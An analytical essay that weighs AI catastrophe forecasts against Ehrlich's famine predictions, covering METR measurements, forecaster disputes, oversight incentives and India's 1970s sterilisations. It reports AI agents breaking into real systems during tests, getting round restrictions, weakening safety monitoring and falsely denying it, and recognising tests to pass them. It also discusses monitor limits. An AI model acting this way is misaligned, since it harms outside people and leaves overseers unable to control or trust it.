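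Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how misleading a few months of data can be. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a range from 5 to 66, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess.

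METR also tested models on work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

On one measure, AI progress is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The *AI 2027* team calculates that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it was open to more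 than one interpretation. Outsiders therefore find the scenario's best result the hardest to check.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as human experts at any mental work) by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by a reader of the essay, rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction it rates as clearly wrong is that open-source models would fade.

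These records are respectable, at least as good as Ehrlich's on population. So far, though, they cover only the easier predictions. *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends for its first two years, and the intelligence explosion and the deaths come after that.

### Dates that move both ways

Much of the press thought *AI 2027* had predicted the end of the world for 2027 and then put it off. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* blames confusion between the mode and the median. The mode, the single most likely year, was 2027 when the scenario came out. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event even odds of having happened, was later. Articles compared the old mode with the new median, which exaggerated the delay. Putting 2027 in the title invited some of this confusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander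 answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move that fast, and suggested reading it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

The medians have changed a lot. The table gives them for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
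| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, in which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August they moved them slightly earlier again. After METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI that a company would rather have alone than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

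Ehrlich also changed his dates. As his deadline for mass starvation approached with no sign of the deaths he had predicted, he extended it to include the 1980s, a change that could only help him by giving the prediction more time to come true. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, listed the old ones and given reasons each time, so it is hard to accuse the group of simply putting off an admission that it was wrong.

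However, the size of the moves is a problem. Lifland's median went from 2060 to 2031 in four years, then later to 2035 within another year, and then several years earlier again in ten months. Anyone planning around such a forecast should give very little weight to the particular year. The wide ranges are another reason for this. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland's 10th percentile was June 2027 and his 90th was October 2070.

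### Pinker and Alexander

The doubters have made fewer forecasts that anyone can grade. The best-known attempt to hold one of them to account is *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate in September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined, saying that debates reward put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He added that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than winning over a crowd.

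Alexander replied with three of Pinker's older statements and argued that each time Pinker had found it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent. The first dates from 2019, when GPT-2 was new. The second comes from a 2022 exchange about whether larger language models would stop making blunders such as miscounting the trophies on a table that held two before somebody added another. Alexander thought they would, and by his account Pinker guessed they wouldn't. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who hosted the exchange, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker more than its abilities did. The third is from 2023, when Pinker observed that AI could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

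GPT-4 could count the trophies. Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months. Pinker was wrong about capability, and more badly wrong than *AI 2027*. But Ehrlich's forecasts were specific enough to check easily, while Pinker gave no date, number or measure, so nobody can work out how wrong he was.

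Pinker doubts the warnings about AI because, he argues, intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right definition of intelligence. He adds that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

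METR's results count slightly against both men's views. A model that can do 27 hours of a programmer's work but cannot design one useful test illustrates the unevenness Pinker describes. But it can also do far more than he seemed to expect, so unevenness is no reason to think progress is about to stop.

These mistakes also do not undermine most of Pinker's case against AI doom, because that case is about what powerful AI would do. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that people who fear extinction start from a few assumptions and add one dubious step after another. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) gave *AI 2027* as an example and quoted its ending at length. He also observed that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three but has not given dates. Robbins (2026), in the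 satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, reports that Pinker calls such probabilities "moods with decimal points". She also points out that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

### A tournament on extinction

One way to test such moods is to compare them with the same people's record on easier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, and 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. They answered about 60 questions, first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams where each side tried to persuade the other. Finally, they read other teams' arguments.

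| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk in question |
|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Humans go extinct because of AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. In comments at Astral Codex Ten, several participants later blamed the discussion. One wrote that the organisers had counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one, that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion, and that one member thought only God could end the world. Another wrote that most of the people worried about AI had a shallow understanding of machine learning. The institute then ran a longer exercise on AI alone, with 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started. The worried group's median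 probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute published a follow-up. Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI did it in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks about a one in ten chance, and the experts had given them about one in four.

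The experts therefore did better on AI, but across all topics the two groups were about equally accurate. The follow-up also found no link between accuracy on these near-term questions and beliefs about extinction, so neither side can use the tournament to claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

### Can a forecast of catastrophe fail?

Pinker is right to complain about missing dates, because a forecast of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe "some day" can never be shown to be wrong. Some warners do give dates. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two of them. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that misaligned AI would end ordinary life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote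 earlier in the year that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds a prediction by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A forecaster's tone is not evidence about whether the forecast is right, though Wennerberg finds it very strange to state such odds so calmly.

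Suppose Shlegeris's year passes without disaster. Somebody who gave disaster a 20 per cent chance thought this outcome 80 per cent likely, and a complete doubter thought it certain. The odds that the doubter is right therefore rise by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. But if the warners renew the same forecast every year, each further year without disaster multiplies those odds by 1.25 again.

| Quiet years in a row | Chance of that if the yearly risk is 20% | Odds shift towards the doubter |
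|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 11% | 9.3 |

Ehrlich was certain, so a single decade was enough to prove him wrong. A warner who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent makes a more honest forecast, but one that is much harder to refute. Repeated warnings of this kind can be discredited, though only slowly.

The doubters' forecasts have the same defect. Nobody can score a forecast of 0.38 per cent by 2100 until the century ends, and Pinker's "preposterous" has no date or number.

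### From capability to catastrophe

Ehrlich's accurate population figures did not make him right about famine, and accurate revenue figures would not make *AI 2027* right about catastrophe.

Good forecasts of AI capability can raise people's estimates of catastrophe without bringing those estimates closer together. The chance of catastrophe from very powerful AI is the chance that somebody builds it multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose good capability forecasts lead two people to raise their estimate of the first number from 50 to 90 per cent. If one puts the second number at 20 per cent, their overall estimate should rise from 10 to 18 per cent. If the other puts it at 1 per cent, theirs should rise from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. Their overall estimates still differ by a factor of twenty.

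*AI 2027* makes this second step sound much more certain than its writers think it is. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had forced themselves to pick particular goals for the AI, and had given that choice perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. The motive for the killing is therefore largely a guess. The figure isn't their estimate of catastrophe, because an AI with other goals might be just as deadly.

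Some of their smaller predictions concern danger, and a couple of these were too optimistic. They predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a Google chatbot told a user to die. The AI Futures Project lists as a possible counterexample the July 2025 episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it. They also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but in August they judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet secure against their own AI agents. Such misses are better evidence about the second step than correct revenue forecasts are, though these failures fall far short of extinction.

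### Forecasts and company plans

If documents like *AI 2027* are really company plans, as Recht argues, even their correct capability forecasts show little skill.

If he is right, the predictions that did best should be those the companies had the most power over. The grades fit this fairly well. Revenue was ahead of schedule and most measures of computing power were on it, while the predictions about China's policy and AI's prominence in a public survey were wrong. But software scores and security both came in below the forecast, even though the companies wanted to improve them. With so few predictions, chance could produce the same pattern.

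Companies also miss their own targets. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by a safety researcher, expected events to clearly falsify that by the middle of the year. Warners who predict that the industry's plans will fail are not just repeating those plans. It is also reasonable for a forecast to rely on somebody's plans. A person who sees a well-funded builder pouring foundations can sensibly predict a house. Such a forecast takes no special insight, which is Recht's point, but it can still be correct.

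The objection is much weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, because the fear is common outside the companies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. They did not take that figure from a company's targets, though they could still be wrong.

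Recht also argues, borrowing from the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz, that more science rarely settles a political dispute, because each side finds new things to question and powerful people eventually decide without them. The tournament supports this rather well. The institute paid experts and superforecasters to argue for months, and they ended with nearly the same numbers they started with.

### Owning up

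Ehrlich conceded some mistakes but "no basic ones". The AI Futures Project has been much more open about its mistakes. It graded its own predictions and admitted an error in a graph it had circulated. In November it wrote that its model had been wrong, because even the most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that METR's estimates implied. Cotra has publicly graded her own forecasts more than once. In her review of 2025 at Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

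Forecasters who grade their own work may still be tempted to excuse their misses. The *AI 2027* team's worst miss was on AI's public prominence. They said they should perhaps have chosen a different measure, because AI does seem more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may well be right, but most people say the same about a measure that goes against them.

In his September letter, Pinker apologised for any offence but repeated his 2022 argument about intelligence and maintained that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander called this stubborn. The criticism is fair on capability, since Pinker's examples of what AI could not do went out of date within a year or two, but neither man has anything to retract yet on catastrophe.

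## Would the forces that prevented famine also prevent an AI catastrophe?

Plant breeders, traders and governments kept Asia fed partly because hunger is easy to notice and many people gain from reducing it. Anyone who expects similar efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe is assuming that the danger from AI has similar features. It seems to lack some of them, and people disagree about others.

| Feature | Food shortage | Dangerous AI |
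|---|---|---|
| Early damage | Prices climb and people go hungry well before most of them die | People have caught many small incidents, but a system might conceal a serious fault |
| Price | Grain costs more as it runs short | Systems sell for more as they become more capable, safe or not |
| Time to respond | Years or decades | Disputed, from months to decades |
| Second attempts | A failed crop ruins a district or a season | Failures so far have been local, but those of more capable systems might not be |
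| Who profits from a solution | Farmers at once, breeders hardly at all | Companies gain from reliable systems, but little from ruling out rare disasters |
| Resistance to the remedy | Pests evolve but cannot plan | Some AI agents have already got round controls, for reasons that remain unclear |

### Prices and early signs

Indian officials had ways of measuring hunger long before Ehrlich wrote. In the 1880s the colonial government drew up Famine Codes, which required district officers to watch grain prices, migration and petty crime. If these suggested distress, the officers opened "test works", which offered hard labour for very low pay. A large turnout meant people were desperate, and full relief followed. Maharashtra's relief works of the 1970s descended from this system.

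High prices also led merchants and farmers to help without orders from officials, whether or not they cared about the hungry.

In China's famine of 1959–61 both kinds of signal failed. The local officials responsible for the harvest also reported its size, and they competed to report records. Some moved the plants from several fields into one to impress inspectors. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million, and took grain from the villages based on the inflated figure. It had already abolished the private grain trade, so there were no market prices to check the reports against.

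As the danger from AI grows, no price rises to reward companies for reducing it. Companies can charge more for more capable systems, so if capability brings danger, they have a financial incentive to increase both.

Customers and regulators punish failures they can see. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, accusing the company of withholding footage, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in 2024. Waymo, a rival with a better safety record, kept expanding.

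That kind of punishment is too weak to deter a company from risking a very large disaster. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a test, and that skipping it adds a one in a thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it gains $0.5 billion on average by skipping the test.

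### Time and second attempts

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case that people will have time to correct mistakes. It distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the slow process of people adopting those products. A model can do a task in a test and still be too unreliable to sell. Even useful inventions spread slowly. Factories, for example, took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. On this view, AI's effects will unfold over decades, and people will fix the harms as they appear. A course page at Aalborg University summarises the argument as saying that existing institutions would be enough to keep humans in control.

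Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a company would not put an AI in charge of anything important until it had done well at smaller jobs, so a badly flawed system would fail early, while it could do little harm. They favour resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it, over drastic measures against a superintelligence.

One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that an invention can arrive gradually and still be unlike every earlier one. The logic is correct, but it leaves open whether AI is such an invention.

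A stronger objection is that slow adoption delays only the harms that come from wide use. AI companies run their own newest models before anyone else does, and using AI to speed up AI research doesn't require the rest of the economy to adopt it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

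AI is also advancing much faster than population grew. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year when Ehrlich wrote, while the length of the tasks AI can complete is growing about tenfold a year.

Farmers and breeders could usually try again after a failure, though a shared weakness made failures much larger. The corn blight of 1970 destroyed roughly 15 per cent of the American crop because about 80 per cent of the plants had the same inherited weakness to it. Seed companies still had older lines without the weakness and soon went back to them. An AI company may run many copies of one model, all of which share its faults. The company can also go back to an older model, but only if people still control the computers.

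*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb. Von Neumann thought the dangers of technology had no general cure and could be managed only through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He was fairly hopeful because people had come through similar tests before. Nielsen largely agrees with him about the past, but is more worried about superhuman AI because it might create new dangers faster than people can adapt to them, and might itself be dangerous. He suspects that many economists don't share this worry because they have little sense of how much destructive power may remain undiscovered in the physical world.

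### Who pays for the remedy

Foundations and governments, rather than private companies, paid for the most important step of the Green Revolution, the breeding of short wheat. Farmers profited from the wheat immediately, but a company that had spent twenty years breeding it would have earned very little, because farmers could save the seed. Simon's argument that high prices lead to solutions is a much better explanation of why farmers adopted the seed and drilled wells than of who bred the wheat.

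Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and part of that work pays for itself. Customers want a system that follows instructions, and companies spend heavily on providing one. Companies have much less to gain from proving that a future system has no rare, concealed fault, because customers can't tell whether it has one.

Jason Crawford thinks people underrate how much dedicated technical work safety takes. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 exchange of letters, he and Collier discuss what such work might look like, and he compares METR to Underwriters Laboratories, the American body that set standards for electrical parts and building materials from the 1890s. He credits the laboratory with a dramatic fall in fires. The comparison leaves out the insurers, who paid for the laboratory because they lost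 money whenever a building burned, and who could refuse to cover a building that failed its standards.

METR has no such power. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

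Competition limits how much a company will voluntarily spend on safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed Anthropic's retreats on safety. The list included dropping a promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict filters against biological weapons and support for a California safety law when such laws were unpopular. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises standards for everyone, and said it works much better if that company is at the frontier.

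Those choices cost Anthropic money, so competition does not eliminate spending on safety. But the strategy limits that spending, because a company that must stay at the frontier can't accept any precaution that would make it fall behind.

### The incidents of 2026

AI agents misbehaved in public often enough in 2026 to test the normal-technology view. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by its agents, according to Fortune. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, and the targets were real.

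The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar when it set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some involving American government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone and got round a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

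Much of this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The damage was mostly small, and the developers disclosed it and changed their practices. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and the institute stopped leaving internet access on by default. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety.

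The models also appear to have improved. Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer model's output also raised the possibility that it was in a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

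Some incidents did only mild damage, but people took much longer to notice them than that suggests. Information Age covered the breach of an Australian health portal, and Fortune covered the false police tip.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who learned of it late |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | Anthropic, in August |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government, in September |
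| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders | July | The police, about two months later |

In the seven months it took Anthropic to find the January incident, the length of tasks the best models could do probably grew nearly fourfold. A gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse went unnoticed for eleven months, according to a security blogger's reading of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

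Anthropic first missed the January case because its search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, left out a set of tests with internet access. It then searched 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet use, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. The size of the search is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing its own kind of model. If the reviewing model excused the same behaviour that the reviewed model did, the search would have missed it, much as China's government missed the shortage in its villages.

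Noticing a fault did not always lead to fixing it, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. It had also told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, but according to Mowshowitz, it later walked the letter back.

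### When the hazard can act

Crop pests can adapt to resistant varieties. In 1973 the International Rice Research Institute released IR26, a rice bred to resist the brown planthopper, and within about three years the insects had evolved to feed on it. Breeders turned to other sources of resistance, and they have had to keep doing so as the insects adapt. An AI system might be harder to guard against because, unlike a planthopper, it might recognise a test and behave safely until it was widely deployed.

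A capable but misaligned AI that understood its situation could behave well in tests and at small jobs until it had enough power to stop people from correcting it. This is the main objection to the argument that flawed systems will fail early, when they can do little damage.

In a cruder case, ABC News reported in October that two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company caught both agents, so neither is the expert deceiver that people fear, but they show that a system can weaken the means of correcting it without any grand plan.

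A central question in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is whether such deception could already be going unnoticed. The report argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to oversee them. If so, the lack of any sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. The company lists among the report's limitations that it may be underestimating how strong these capabilities are and how often models recognise tests.

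Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous fault, and it passes a test that a sound model always passes.

| Chance that the test catches a real fault | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 0%, because the model recognises the test | 10% |

METR's reviewers doubted that the chance of catching a fault was high. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring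 was weaker than outsiders could tell. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but cut nothing from it.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May about the risk that Anthropic's models would automate research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not shown this risk to be very low. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that the model could not do the work.

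AI models' limited abilities protect against catastrophe, but that protection disappears as models improve, and the limits are getting harder to confirm. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November Kinniment and colleagues had warned in the title of their update that such capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

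Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made the same distinction between present and future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Incidents since then suggest he was a little generous about those current models, but they don't show whether his worry about later ones is justified.

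### A Green Revolution for alignment

Simon believed that more people would bring more solutions, and AI can now add researchers much faster than population growth can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. This is the best evidence so far that AI could help correct its own failures.

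All ten were failures that the researchers already knew how to measure, so an agent could try a method, read the score and try again. Models have done much worse at work without a score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would score 60 per cent or more on 92 pairs about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little judgement. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

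Plant breeders could measure their progress from the beginning. A farmer could plant two varieties side by side and weigh the grain a few months later to see which had done better. Yield was an imperfect measure. IR8 had very high yields but produced chalky rice that many people disliked, though anyone who ate it could tell. Cotra warns that with AI, it is hard to know whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests.

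Yield is also an average, so a few dozen plots are enough to estimate it, whereas safety from catastrophe depends on the worst case. If a model passes *n* tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 failures a day in a system used ten million times a day. Showing with the same confidence that there would be fewer than one a day would take about 30 million clean tests, and each would have to resemble real use closely enough for the model to behave the same way.

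An alignment method would be comparable to short wheat if it kept working as models became more capable, including on faults its inventors had not thought to measure. It would also have to be cheap enough for companies to adopt without waiting for their rivals. It would not remove every danger because, as Nielsen points out, a dictator or a doomsday cult could use a perfectly obedient system to do enormous damage.

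Such a method would spread faster if companies could check one another's results. From the 1960s, Borlaug's programme posted sets of wheat seed to breeders in dozens of countries, who grew the same varieties in their own soil and sent back the yields. AI companies have a strong reason not to share results in this way. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's assessment of its research, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Some secrecy may be good for safety, since it could slow a race. But Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies learn about competitors' safety work mainly from publications, and that these usually contain too little detail for them to copy the work.

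## What did acting on the famine warnings cost, and what follows for AI policy?

If AI companies gain too little from ruling out rare disasters, governments may have to make them do it. People who distrust that idea often point to what governments did about overpopulation. The most notorious case is India from June 1975 to March 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi ruled under a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and censored the press.

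### Sterilisation in India's Emergency

Gandhi's younger son Sanjay, who held no government office, drew up his own five-point programme. According to Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, its main point was sterilisation, and the other four were tree planting, literacy, slum clearance and an end to dowries. The sterilisation campaign began in April 1976. Sanjay Gandhi gave every state's chief minister a quota, and they competed to exceed their quotas.

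Scott Alexander's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes an account of how officials pressured and forced people into sterilisation. Government employees lost pay and promotion until they were sterilised or persuaded enough other people to be. Rickshaw drivers needed a sterilisation certificate to renew their licences, and hospitals withheld free treatment from people without one. Police picked up poor men at bus stops and railway stations without asking their age or whether they were married. According to the historian Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008), quoted in Bet On It's *India, 1977*, officials also made irrigation water, electricity and ration cards conditional on sterilisation. At three in the morning on 6 November 1976, police with loudspeakers woke Uttawar, a mostly Muslim village south of Delhi, and rounded up the men, and more than 800 sterilisations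 followed.

| Year to March | Sterilisations in India |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 1.4 million |
| 1976 | 2.7 million |
| 1977 | 8.3 million |
| 1978 | 0.9 million |

The usual figure of eight million therefore covers only one year of the Emergency. About three-quarters of that year's operations were vasectomies. Nobody knows how many people agreed freely, though Alexander guesses well below half. A commission of inquiry later linked 1,774 deaths to the operations.

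All this did little to slow population growth. Even if each of the 8.3 million operations had prevented two births, the total would have been 16.6 million, less than 15 months' growth for a country of about 620 million people growing by 2.2 per cent a year. The backlash then undid part of the effect. Malkin reported for Time, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, that the campaign did more than any other issue to lose Gandhi the 1977 election. Sterilisations fell by almost nine-tenths the next year. According to *Sterilization regret in India*, vasectomy almost disappeared from the programme, and women have had most of the sterilisations ever since.

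### How far was Ehrlich responsible?

Alexander writes that Ehrlich's ideas led to several million forced sterilisations "with his full support and consent". Ehrlich certainly supported forced sterilisation; he wanted India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause". He was astonished that Americans were horrified by the idea of making food aid conditional on population control. In 2015 he said that if he wrote the book again, his language would be even more apocalyptic.

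It is much harder to show that Ehrlich caused the sterilisation campaign. India began the world's first national family planning programme in 1952, and *Contraceptive sterilisation* notes that the country began offering financial incentives for sterilisation in 1959. India's health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for fathers of three in 1967, a year before Ehrlich's book endorsed the idea.

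Alexander also counts President Johnson among Ehrlich's supporters, and says Johnson told India's prime minister that aid depended on sterilising lots of people. Johnson did use food as leverage during the drought, releasing American grain in small batches while he pressed India to invest in farming and promote birth control. But he started more than two years before *The Population Bomb* came out, and he left office eight months after it did.

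Connelly's work supports a broader charge against Western alarm. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* cites him to show that the effort to limit the size of Indian families went back decades and began as a global project. American foundations, United Nations agencies and Indian officials worked on it together. Capital Research Center, a conservative group hostile to those foundations, says the World Bank lent $66 million for sterilisation in the 1970s. Alexander says the bank made its help during the Emergency conditional on more sterilisations. The bank's president, Robert McNamara, visited in November 1976 and praised the government's efforts.

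Indian officials acted mainly for reasons other than famine. In a 1976 statement reprinted in *Getting family planning and population back on track*, the health minister, Karan Singh, called for a "direct assault" on population growth because it was holding back the economy. India had just brought in a record grain harvest. The scholars Christophe Jaffrelot and Pratinav Anil, cited in the Hindustan Times, also see an element of eugenics in the campaign, which they say targeted minorities and lower castes. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes how officials used far more force in some districts than in others. That pattern fits officials chasing quotas better than a general fear of hunger.

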